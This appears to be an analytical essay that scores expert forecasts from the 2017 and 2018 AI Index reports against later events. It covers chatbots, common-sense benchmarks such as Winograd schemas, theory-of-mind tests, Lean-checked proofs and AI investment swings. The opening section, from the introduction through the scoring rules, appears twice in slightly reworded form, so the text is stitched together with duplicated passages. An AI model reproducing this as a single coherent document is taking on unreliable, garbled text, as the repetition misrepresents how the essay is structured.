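# The expert essays in the 2017 and 2018 AI Index reports, scored as predictions

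## What did the experts write, and how can it be scored?

The AI Index is an annual report from Stanford University that gathers data on artificial intelligence (AI), such as counts of papers, course enrolments, investment and scores on standard tests. It grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project launched in December 2014 to reassess the field about every five years for at least a century. Grosz and Stone (2018) explain in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* that the Index supplies yearly figures between those larger studies.

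The first AI Index report came out in November 2017. Yoav Shoham of Stanford chaired the steering committee, which also included Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT, and Jack Clark of OpenAI. The committee had grown from four members to nine by the second report, in December 2018.

In AI Index (2017), the editors warned that the report "may overestimate progress in technical areas by only tracking well-defined benchmarks". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems with each other and with people. The editors reasoned that people tend to keep consistent records where progress has been good. The charts left out conversation and planning, which had no agreed benchmarks, and common sense, which had progressed so little that nobody knew how to measure it. To make up for these gaps, the editors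 printed an Expert Forum of nine signed essays by ten authors. Four of the ten (Horvitz, Mackworth, Rus and Thrun) also sat on the Index's advisory committee, so the panel was not fully independent of the Index.

The Expert Forum appeared only in 2017. *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018) instead has three short signed notes under the heading "What's Missing?". The 2017 report had a section with the same title, but the editors wrote it themselves. They wanted the 2018 notes to suggest ways of expanding the Index, so the contributors had little reason to forecast anything.

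| Year | Author | Position at the time | Main subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | Barbara Grosz | Harvard; first chair of AI100's standing committee | Measuring how AI affects people |
| 2017 | Eric Horvitz | Microsoft; designer of AI100 | The value of the Index and how to refine it |
| 2017 | Kai-Fu Lee | Sinovation Ventures, an investment firm | AI in China |
| 2017 | Alan Mackworth | University of British Columbia | A wish list of further data |
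| 2017 | Andrew Ng | Coursera and Stanford | AI as "the new electricity" |
| 2017 | Daniela Rus | MIT | Benefits of AI and robotics |
| 2017 | Megan Smith and Susan Alzner | Smith: former US chief technology officer, at shift7; Alzner: UN Non-Governmental Liaison Service | Diversity, ethics and who takes part |
| 2017 | Sebastian Thrun | Stanford and Udacity | Repetitive work and creativity |
| 2017 | Michael Wooldridge | Head of computer science at Oxford | Whether the AI boom would end badly |
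| 2018 | Francesca Rossi | IBM; on leave from the University of Padova | Common sense, dialogue and causality |
| 2018 | Rodney Brooks | MIT | Why robot shipments are a poor measure of AI |
| 2018 | Toby Walsh | UNSW Sydney and TU Berlin | Government spending and military use |

### Four kinds of statement

These texts hold fewer forecasts than their authors' standing might suggest. Their statements fall into four kinds:

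- Predictions with a date or a loose period. Thrun believed that AI would free people from repetitive work "in the not-so-distant future".
- Predictions with no date. Rus expected AI to bring customised health care, and did not say when.
- Descriptions of AI at the time. Rossi wrote in 2018 that question-answering systems could not sustain a dialogue.
- Requests for metrics. Walsh wanted figures on how far armed forces were developing and adopting AI.

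The essays rarely give calendar years. Only Wooldridge named a future check on his own forecast. He predicted that the AI boom would deflate gently, and he looked forward to comparing that prediction with the AI Index report for 2027. Lee cited the Chinese government's target of becoming a global centre of AI innovation by 2030. Mackworth mentioned that the organisers of RoboCup, a robot football competition, hope to field a team by 2050 that can beat the human world champions.

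Lee and Mackworth both quoted other people's targets, but only Lee endorsed the one he quoted. He wrote that China carries out its plans well, gave high-speed rail as an example, and expected AI policy to go the same way, so the target is partly his own prediction. Mackworth suggested only that RoboCup might be a good source of metrics. He gave no view on whether the robots would win, so the outcome in 2050 can't count for or against him.

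### Rules and verdicts

Many sentences in the essays make several claims, so the first step is to separate the claims and score each one. Otherwise, a sentence with one correct claim and two wrong ones could count as a success.

A second rule is that a statement about what AI cannot do today does not count as a prediction that it never will. Horvitz, for example, called the common sense of a toddler "out of reach by today's AI technologies". He was describing AI in 2017, so his sentence can be true whatever the systems of 2026 can do. Experts choose which limits to stress, and stressing a limit may hint that it will last. I think this objection has some force, but to score the hint we would have to invent a date for Horvitz and then mark him against it.

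## What did the experts write, and how can it be scored?

The AI Index is an annual report from Stanford University that gathers data on artificial intelligence (AI), such as the number of papers published, course enrolments, investment and scores on standard tests. It grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which Stanford launched in December 2014. The study's organisers intend to reassess the field about every five years for at least a century. Grosz and Stone (2018) explain in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* that the Index supplies yearly figures between those larger studies.

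The first edition came out in November 2017. Yoav Shoham of Stanford chaired the steering committee, which also included Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT, and Jack Clark of OpenAI. By the second edition, in December 2018, the committee had grown from four members to nine.

In AI Index (2017), the editors warned that the report "may overestimate progress in technical areas by only tracking well-defined benchmarks". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems with each other and with people. The editors reasoned that people tend to keep consistent records where progress has been good. The charts left out conversation and planning, which had no clear standard benchmarks, and common sense, where there had been so little progress that it was hard to measure. To make up for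 such gaps, the editors printed an Expert Forum of nine signed essays by ten authors. Four of the ten (Horvitz, Mackworth, Rus and Thrun) also sat on the Index's advisory committee.

The Expert Forum appeared only in 2017. *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018) instead has three short signed notes under the heading "What's Missing?", which the 2017 report had used for an unsigned section. Experts used the 2018 notes to suggest ways to expand the Index, so they had little reason to forecast anything.

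| Year | Author | Position at the time | Main subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | Barbara Grosz | Harvard; first chair of AI100's standing committee | Measuring how AI affects people |
| 2017 | Eric Horvitz | Microsoft; designer of AI100 | The value of the Index and how to refine it |
| 2017 | Kai-Fu Lee | Sinovation Ventures, an investment firm | AI in China |
| 2017 | Alan Mackworth | University of British Columbia | A wish list of further data |
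| 2017 | Andrew Ng | Coursera and Stanford | AI as "the new electricity" |
| 2017 | Daniela Rus | MIT | Benefits of AI and robotics |
| 2017 | Megan Smith and Susan Alzner | Smith: former US chief technology officer, at shift7; Alzner: UN Non-Governmental Liaison Service | Diversity, ethics and who takes part |
| 2017 | Sebastian Thrun | Stanford and Udacity | Repetitive work and creativity |
| 2017 | Michael Wooldridge | Head of computer science at Oxford | Whether the AI boom would end badly |
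| 2018 | Francesca Rossi | IBM; on leave from the University of Padova | Common sense, dialogue and causality |
| 2018 | Rodney Brooks | MIT | Why robot shipments are a poor measure of AI |
| 2018 | Toby Walsh | UNSW Sydney and TU Berlin | Government spending and military use |

### Four kinds of statement

The twelve texts hold fewer forecasts than their authors' standing might suggest. Their statements fall into four kinds:

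- Predictions with a date or a loose period. Thrun believed that AI would free people from repetitive work "in the not-so-distant future".
- Predictions with no date. Rus expected AI to bring customised health care, and did not say when.
- Descriptions of AI at the time. Rossi wrote in 2018 that question-answering systems could not sustain a dialogue.
- Requests for metrics. Walsh wanted figures on how far armed forces were developing and adopting autonomous weapons.

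The essays rarely mention calendar years. Wooldridge predicted that the AI boom would deflate gently and looked forward to comparing his forecast with the AI Index report for 2027. No one else named a future check on their own forecast. Lee cited the Chinese government's target of becoming a global centre of AI innovation by 2030. Mackworth mentioned RoboCup, a robot football competition whose organisers hope to field a team that can beat the human world champions by 2050.

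Lee and Mackworth both cited other people's targets, but only Lee endorsed the one he cited. He told his readers that China carries out its plans well, gave high-speed rail as an example, and expected AI policy to go the same way, so the target is partly his own prediction. Mackworth only thought RoboCup might be a good source of metrics. He gave no view on whether the robots would win, so the 2050 target can't be scored as his prediction.

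### Rules and verdicts

Many of the sentences make several claims, so the first step is to separate the claims and score each one. Otherwise, a sentence with one correct claim and two wrong ones could be scored as correct.

Descriptions need particular care, because saying that today's AI cannot do something is not a prediction that future AI will also fail. Horvitz called the common sense of a toddler "out of reach by today's AI technologies". He was writing about 2017, so the sentence can be true whatever the systems of 2026 can do. Experts do choose which limits to stress, and stressing a limit may suggest that they expect it to last. But scoring Horvitz on that suggestion would require inventing a date he didn't give.

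Vague time spans also need an end date. For a text of November 2017, the end of 2022 is a reasonable end point for "the next few years", but it falls only a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT let anyone use a successor of GPT-3 through a chat window. GPT-3 was a large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Such a model learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and GPT-3 could do many language tasks after seeing a few written examples. A cut-off one year earlier would exclude ChatGPT, and one a few years later would include the investment boom that followed it. Any verdict that a later date would change therefore needs a note saying so.

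Undated predictions are scored on events up to December 2026. They can come true but can hardly fail, because the author can always ask for more time. A correct undated prediction is therefore weaker evidence of foresight than a correct dated one.

Each claim gets one of five verdicts:

- Right: the thing happened as the author described it, and within the period if there was one.
- Partly right: it happened late, in a weaker form, or only in some of the places the author had in mind.
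- Wrong: the period ran out without it, or the opposite happened.
- Too early to say: the period is still open, or there is none, and events so far do not settle the matter.
- Not scorable: the statement is a description or a request, or it is so vague that no outcome could count against it.

For example, the closing paragraph of Ng's essay is about deep learning, which trains many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. Ng wrote that deep learning had already transformed speech recognition and then computer vision, and that the same change was "well underway" in language technology. He wrote that "this will lead to a flourishing of new applications (such as chatbots)". He added that deep learning was also gaining momentum in robotics, where it would lead to many new applications, such as new manufacturing capabilities.

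That makes three claims. The remark that language technology was already changing is an observation about 2017, so it is not scored as a forecast. The expectations about chatbots and robots are both predictions with no date. They need separate verdicts because progress in language software and factory machinery could easily have differed.

Scoring still takes some judgement after the split. Chatbots already existed in 2017, and earlier in the essay Ng listed customer service chatbots among the systems that AI was changing, so he is right only if new ones flourished. He also gave a cause, so if chatbots had flourished because of hand-written rules, he would have been right about the product but wrong about the cause.

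### What the verdicts cannot measure

None of the thirteen authors attached a probability to a prediction, so their predictions can't be graded with the Brier score, the usual measure for forecasters. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all forecasts, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

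When experts give probabilities, their predictions can be compared once the outcome is known. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave this an 81% chance and another quarter only 30%. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which its AI agents had found (Live Science, "Why would you ruin your career?", September 2026). An expert who had said 81% loses 0.04 on that question, and one who had said 30% loses 0.49. If both had written only that AI "may" solve such a problem one day, we could not tell whose prediction was better.

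The verdicts can't be used to rank the authors either. Most authors made only a few scorable claims, each chose their own subject, and some subjects were much safer than others. An author who got two easy predictions right has not shown better judgement than one who made a hard prediction and got half of it right.

### Two forecasts with dates

More precise forecasts were possible at the time. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. They contacted 1,634 people in May and June 2016, and 352 answered. The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The team fitted a curve through each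 person's points and averaged the curves, which gave a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45.

The survey also asked when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones, and respondents expected 20 of them within ten years. The median was 5.6 years for folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop employee, 8.2 for writing simple algorithms in Python and 9.6 for writing a good high-school history essay. They expected routinely proving publishable theorems without human help to take 43 years, which looks very late given the Navier–Stokes result.

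These forecasts are much easier to grade than the essays. Levermore (2023) graded the milestones that had come due and found a Brier score of 0.21, only a little better than answering 50% every time. He admitted that deciding which milestones AI had met was somewhat subjective, so grading still takes judgement even when forecasts include dates and probabilities.

The survey forecasts also varied with the wording of the question and the background of the respondents. Grace and colleagues found that respondents gave a 50% chance of all tasks being automated within 45 years, but a subset asked about all occupations gave the same chance within 122 years, although the two questions are logically similar. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. A later survey in the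 same series, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), notes that its participants are experts in AI with no known special skill at forecasting, which was presumably also true of the experts who wrote for the AI Index.

Walsh, one of those authors, had surveyed experts himself. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) asked them when a computer might do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median year for a 50% chance was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists. Grace and colleagues put their own respondents' figure at 2057 and found the closeness reassuring. That is slightly odd, since Walsh's definition sets a lower bar and should have produced earlier dates. None of these dates appeared in the AI Index, and Walsh's 2018 note there contains no forecast.

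On 1 January 2018, eleven months before his note for the Index, Brooks posted a list of dated predictions on self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review it every year until 2050. He used three labels: NET means "no earlier than" a given year, BY means "by" that year, and NIML means "not in my lifetime", which he set at 2050. Some entries have both a NET and a BY date. For example, he expected the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning no earlier than 2023 and by 2027.

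In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that after eight years his list held up pretty well but was a little too optimistic overall. He counts large language models as the next big thing he had predicted, though he admits he had no idea it would be them. A strict grader might reject that claim, because large language models are themselves a form of deep learning. But Brooks had explained to a commenter in 2018 that he meant a new "poster child" for AI and did not expect deep learning to go away. He was harder on himself about his prediction that a conversational agent with long-term context would be in wide use by 2025, which he marked as too optimistic because language models still lacked a proper lasting memory.

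Brooks (2026) most recently graded his predictions on 26 July 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He settled seven more, some of them early because he thought the outcome was no longer in doubt. Nineteen remain open, five of them NIML, and none has a date before 2030.

The list also has weaknesses. A NET prediction passes as long as the event has not happened yet, however far off it still is. Brooks predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%, so the prediction passes, though he calls the date "probably wildly optimistic". He also has a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have arrived before his date but not in the form people had promised, and he claims his predictions about them were accurate. At least one date also changed in copying, as the original list gives NET 2022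 for the first restricted driverless taxi service in a major US city, while the July 2026 table gives NET 2021.

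## Were they right about dialogue, language understanding and common sense?

Ng made the only clear prediction in this area. He expected deep learning to make chatbots flourish, and he was right. The other experts mostly described the AI of their day or asked for better metrics, so their claims aren't scored. Some of the limits they described were overcome within a year, and at least one was still visible in 2026.

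| Author | Claim | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ng, 2017 | Deep learning will lead to a flourishing of chatbots | Right |
| The editors, 2017 | Chatbots fall far short of human dialogue, and AI has far less common sense than a five-year-old | Not scorable (description) |
| Horvitz, 2017 | A toddler's common sense is out of reach of today's AI | Not scorable (description) |
| Grosz, 2017 | Dialogue, unlike parsing, depends on the speaker's mental state and purposes | Not scorable (a claim about language) |
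| Grosz, 2017 | Researchers should measure how AI affects people | Not scorable (request), met in part |
| Rossi, 2018 | Question-answering systems cannot sustain a dialogue, and common sense is still a challenge | Not scorable (description) |
| Rossi, 2018 | AI needs to find causes, and the Index should track work that joins learning to symbolic methods | Not scorable (request) |

The descriptions were fair at the time. Ana Marasović surveyed the views of language researchers in The Gradient's *NLP’s generalization problem, and how researchers are tackling it* (2018). Systems that matched people on reading tests failed when someone reworded the text without changing its meaning. Marasović concluded that machines would not master conversation, email or summaries until researchers added some human-like common sense to pattern matching. Nobody added common sense as a separate component, but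 ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained mainly on text, does all three. Either the tasks needed less common sense than researchers thought, or the models learned some from the text.

### Chatbots and long conversations

Ng gave no date, but the flourishing he predicted came within about five years, with ChatGPT. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Ng was also right about the cause, since chatbots like ChatGPT run on deep neural networks.

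Chatbots can now keep up a conversation for hours, which the question-answering systems Rossi described could not. But they do it less well than their single answers suggest. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations on six kinds of writing task. Performance was 39% lower on average when the simulated user revealed the requirements bit by bit than when the model got them all at once.

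The researchers split the loss into two parts. "Aptitude" is how well a model does in its best runs, and "unreliability" is the gap between its best and worst runs. Aptitude fell only a little and unreliability rose a lot, so the models could still do the tasks but often went wrong and never recovered. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) lists GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models tested. All three date from early 2025, so the 39% may well be out of date.

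Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that the drop is real but attribute it to a different cause, a gap between what users mean and how the models interpret them. They report that a method for closing this gap recovered much of the lost performance. If they are right, Grosz chose her example well. She had pointed out that a program can parse a sentence without knowing why anyone said it, but that dialogue depends on the speaker's purposes.

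### Working out what other people believe

Grosz also mentioned the speaker's mental state. Psychologists have a standard test of whether children can understand another person's mental state, called the false-belief task. A child watches someone put an object in one place and leave. Somebody else then moves the object, and the child has to say where the first person will look for it. Most children under four give the object's real location.

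*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the early results. Kosinski used forty newly written tasks, so that models could not have memorised the answers, and found that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Ullman, who was more sceptical, altered a familiar story in which a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes that it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still answered that the person believed it contained chocolate. It may have been repeating the usual answer to a familiar story.

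Newer models do much better. An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adapted a study by the psychologists Birch and Bloom on the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to let what you know affect your judgement of what others know. The researchers ran 1,350 trials on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. GPT-5 assigned a probability of about 100% to the container where the character should expect the object and 0% to the one that held it. GPT-4o assigned the correct container only 43% in one condition and about 77% in others. Birch and Bloom published their study in 2007, so its design may have been in GPT-5's training data, although the researchers varied the names, colours and objects.

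Models still make mistakes on harder tests. *OmniToM* (2026) has models spell out the beliefs in a story. On false-belief stories, GPT-5 scored 86.5 out of 100 for each belief's type of content and 86.2 for its source. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.3 and 93.0.

Stanford HAI also describes KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions on the difference between belief and knowledge, which researchers gave to 24 models. GPT-4o scored 98.2% on true beliefs but 64.4% when a user stated a false belief in the first person. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Newer models scored 95% when the false belief belonged to a third person, so they can evidently keep track of a mistaken view. A likely explanation is that they correct the user when asked only what the user believes, which is a real fault in a dialogue system but one a toddler would be unlikely to show.

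### Rossi's yardsticks and the Index's own benchmarks

Rossi suggested three ways to follow progress. The best known was the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed as an alternative to the Turing test. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, and the change alters what a pronoun refers to:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large.
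- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

In the first sentence "it" is the trophy, and in the second it is the suitcase. People see this at once because they know how objects fit into containers. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a program that always picks the nearest noun gets 50%. The rules also exclude pairs that word associations alone would settle, such as one about a fast racecar and a slow school bus, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

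*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that six systems attempted 60 pronoun problems at the only competition, in 2016, and the best got 58%. The company Nuance had offered $25,000 for accuracy close to the human level of 92–96%, but withdrew the prize unclaimed in 2018 (Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield, 2023, *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality*). Rossi recommended the test in December 2018. Kocijan and colleagues report that a language model had reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences by May 2019, and another had reached 90.1% by November.

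The Aristo project at the Allen Institute for AI tested software on school science exams. In 2016 the best entry in the institute's public contest got 59% on eighth-grade questions. In September 2019 the institute announced that Aristo had scored over 90% on the multiple-choice part of New York's eighth-grade exam and over 83% on the twelfth-grade one. Both 2019 scores exclude questions with diagrams.

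IBM Debater did less well. In February 2019 it argued for subsidising preschools in a debate in San Francisco against the champion debater Harish Natarajan. Natarajan won because audience support for the subsidies fell from 79% to 62% during the debate, while opposition rose from 13% to 30%. The two sides took turns giving speeches of fixed length, so even a win for IBM would have shown little about whether its system could sustain a dialogue.

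Besides parsing and machine translation, the 2018 report tracked two language benchmarks released that year. One was the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of 7,787 school science questions. Shoham and colleagues reported that scores on its Challenge Set, the 2,590 questions that two simple algorithms had both got wrong, rose from 27% to 42% during 2018. ARC has no standard human score, but OpenAI reported 96.3% for GPT-4 in March 2023, which leaves little doubt that AI has reached human level on it.

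The other benchmark was GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, one based on Winograd schemas. It came out in May 2018, and by October the best system had closed about half the gap between the first baseline and non-expert human performance. Shoham and colleagues put human performance at about 90%, while the GLUE leaderboard later used 87.1. Systems passed 87.1 in mid-2019, and Google's T5 model reached 90.3 in October 2019.

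Systems therefore reached or came close to human level on four of the five measures, three of them within about a year of Rossi's note. These results may not settle whether the systems had common sense.

### Did the tests measure common sense?

Kocijan and colleagues think that machines beat the Winograd challenge without settling whether they have common sense. They are credible critics, because two of them, Davis and Morgenstern, helped to create the test, and Kocijan built the system that reached 72.5%. A language model can learn enough patterns from text to choose the noun that a pronoun refers to, although the test's creators had assumed that a machine would need common sense to do this because people use it. Choosing the right noun in a sentence about size does not guarantee that the model can use the same fact to plan how to load a box.

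They also cite experiments by Elazar and colleagues, who blamed the high scores on lax marking, leftover clues in the sentences and overlap with the training data. When Elazar's team corrected for these problems, the models did much worse. The test was also narrow, since only one schema dealt with people reasoning about each other's knowledge. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had foreseen the outcome, and his forecast was better than most in the AI Index. He warned Davis in a February 2011 email that engineers would find clever brute-force methods for the challenge without solving the problem of understanding.

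Later models weaken this argument. Kocijan and colleagues concede that Elazar's team studied models trained specifically for the task, and that the analysis does not cover models that learned from raw text alone. They also suggest possible better tests, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions. Current chatbots routinely answer such questions. Stanford HAI also reports that AI agents' scores rose from 12% to about 66% on OSWorld, a benchmark of real computer tasks across several operating systems. It is hard to see how a system could complete those tasks by exploiting quirks in pronoun questions.

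Horvitz changed his assessment too. In March 2023 he and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, about their experiments with an early version of GPT-4. In one, they asked it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 proposed laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three to spread the laptop's weight. The team wrote that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early but incomplete form of general AI. The paper is good evidence of Horvitz's view but weak evidence of GPT-4's abilities, because the team chose many of the examples by hand, outsiders could not test the same version, and Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI. It would have been unfair to read his remark about toddlers as a forecast that the limit would last.

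### Tasks that small children manage

AI lagged furthest behind young children in vision. For *BabyVision* (2026), Chen, Xie and colleagues wrote 388 questions about pictures, with tasks such as following a line through a tangle, finding a matching shape or counting blocks in a stack. They discarded pictures that needed much reading or cultural knowledge, and two experts checked that each question could be answered mainly by looking.

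Adults scored 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, and in a pilot study it was about 20% behind six-year-olds. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* gives 34.4% for GPT-5.2 and 14.2% for Claude 4.5 Opus. No model scored above 20.5% on counting three-dimensional blocks, a task on which people got everything right.

Two other studies from early 2026 support the same conclusion. *KidVis* (2026) reports a large gap between models and people on ten kinds of simple visual task. *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) uses picture puzzles from primary-school tests in Zambia and India. Models' scores ranged from near chance to 78%, and they had the most trouble with folding, reflection and rotation.

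Part of the gap may come from the answer format. People often solve a maze by drawing on it, while the models had to reply in words. When Chen and colleagues let image and video generators draw their answers, they saw promising but unreliable gains in tracking lines and spotting small differences.

The scores are also changing quickly. LLM Stats' *BabyVision* leaderboard lists Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 68.5%. Several of BabyVision's authors work at Moonshot, so the company may have given these skills special attention. Chen and colleagues tested models from late 2025, so their results don't show how GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 would do.

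Tracing a line also isn't quite what Horvitz meant by common sense, since a model that loses track of a line may still know that a dropped cup will break. Physical tasks are a closer test. Stanford HAI reports that robots succeed at only 12% of household tasks, though clumsy hardware may explain some of the failures. Models seem to have passed the toddler on written problems by about 2023, but they were still behind in seeing and handling things at the start of 2026.

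### Combining learning with symbols and causes

Rossi wanted the Index to follow work that combines machine learning with symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. One example now comes from mathematics, where language models write proofs in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Lean's symbolic checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Otherwise it returns an error, and the model tries again.

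This combination has produced major results. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P versus NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson's "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026) notes that both come with Lean versions. In October OpenAI had posted 722 mathematical manuscripts. The Xena Project's "...and the proof is checked in Lean" (November 2026) reports that about 45% of them came with proof code that a computer can check.

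Rossi was therefore right to watch this area, but her proposed metric might have missed what happened. She suggested counting conference papers by searching their titles, which can easily leave out the method. It is harder to judge her claim that many fields need to move from correlation to causation so that people can intervene as well as predict. Lean can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises but not whether a drug cures a disease, so these proofs support only the symbolic half of her case.

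### Measuring effects on people

Grosz wanted researchers to judge AI systems by their "impact on the people whose lives they affect", as well as their efficiency. The Index now has a chapter on responsible AI, and much of it is about missing data. Stanford HAI checked which benchmark results the developers of seven leading models publish. Almost all report results for general ability, but the table for safety, fairness and similar qualities is mostly empty. Only Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two of those tests. Developers also run internal checks, but they rarely publish them in a form outsiders can compare.

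Even a complete table would not fully satisfy Grosz, because most of these benchmarks score a model's answers to fixed prompts, with no person involved. INTIMA also works this way, using 368 prompts to test how chatbots respond to people seeking companionship. The four models tested encouraged attachment more often than they set boundaries, but this does not show what happens to users.

Other parts of the chapter come closer. Zhang and colleagues studied more than 35,000 excerpts from real conversations with the companion app Replika and identified six kinds of harm, including verbal abuse and privacy violations. The Index also counts reported AI incidents, which rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. That count depends on how much people use AI and how often they report problems, so it can't show whether a typical system has become more harmful.

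Grosz had also asked for the number of companies that had considered whether they should build a given system at all. The nearest figure comes from a survey by the Index and the consultancy McKinsey. It found that the share of organisations with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025, though a company can have such a policy without considering whether it should build a particular system.

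## Were they right about general AI and an AI bubble?

Wooldridge made the most testable forecast in the Expert Forum. He expected the AI boom to deflate within a few years without a crash, and investment did fall by 44% between 2021 and 2023. It has since reached new records, so his further prediction that no AI winter would follow is still open. He made no prediction about general AI, meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can, and wrote only that nobody knew how to measure progress towards it. Researchers have since tried several measures, and the same models score very differently on them.

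| Author | Claim | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wooldridge, 2017 | There is an AI bubble | Not scorable (description) |
| Wooldridge, 2017 | Some deflation is inevitable within the next few years | Right |
| Wooldridge, 2017 | The deflation will be gentle | Partly right |
| Wooldridge, 2017 | No backlash like the AI winter will follow | Too early to say |
| Wooldridge, 2017 | Nobody knows how to measure progress towards general AI | Not scorable (description) |
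| Wooldridge, 2017 | A test is needed, partly to address or dispel fears of a sudden rise | Not scorable (request), met in part |
| Mackworth, 2017 | Captchas, RoboCup and perhaps the Turing test could supply metrics | Not scorable (request) |

### The fall of 2022 and 2023

In his AI Index essay, Wooldridge compared the AI boom with the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. His "great fear" was another AI winter, a period in which funding and interest collapse after AI fails to meet expectations. One winter followed the 1980s boom in expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules. He thought another winter was unlikely because AI was "delivering on competence" and major companies had learned to use it productively.

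One test of the forecast is Stanford HAI's yearly total of private investment, mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings in AI companies worldwide. If deflation means a fall in that total from one year to the next, it has happened twice since 2017.

| Year | Corporate investment in AI ($ billion) | Change on previous year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 53.7 | +59% |
| 2018 | 79.6 | +48% |
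| 2019 | 103.3 | +30% |
| 2020 | 221.9 | +115% |
| 2021 | 360.7 | +63% |
| 2022 | 253.3 | −30% |
| 2023 | 201.0 | −21% |
| 2024 | 253.0 | +26% |
| 2025 | 581.7 | +130% |

The first fall came in 2022, so he counts as right if "the next few years" runs to the end of that year. A cut-off one year earlier would make him wrong.

Wooldridge also got less right than the verdict suggests. He considered AI spending in 2017 a bubble, but investment grew to nearly seven times its 2017 level before it fell. In 2023 it was still almost four times that level, and it has not returned to it since. Rising interest rates also hurt technology investment generally in 2022, so the fall may have had little to do with disappointment in AI.

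Wooldridge wrote cautiously that there was "cause for hope" of a gentle deflation, and "partly right" seems a fair score. Yearly investment fell by 44% in two years, which is a large drop, but most of it came from mergers and acquisitions, which fell by 53%. Private investment, which includes venture capital for start-ups, fell by 28%. The Nasdaq share index lost more than three quarters of its value after the dot-com boom, although share prices and yearly investment aren't directly comparable.

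### The boom of 2025 and 2026

The recovery was much bigger than the fall. Investment in 2025 was 61% above the 2021 peak, and much of the money went into very large deals. Stanford HAI counted 28 private funding events of more than $1 billion, up from 15 in 2024.

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold about $81 billion of shares, more than all the AI investment in the series for 2018. The Associated Press called this the largest initial public offering on record in "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever" (November 2026). The company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. Its shares fell below the offer price within a week, as Thomas Terrats wrote in Fortune's "Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?" (December 2026). By 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's "OpenAI's revenue growth rate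 is reportedly stagnating..." (December 2026).

The boom also has real income behind it. Xinhua's "Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth" (November 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion for Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. This partly supports Wooldridge's view that there is "substance" under the bubble. But many of Nvidia's customers buy chips with investors' money, so its revenue would fall too if investors lost confidence.

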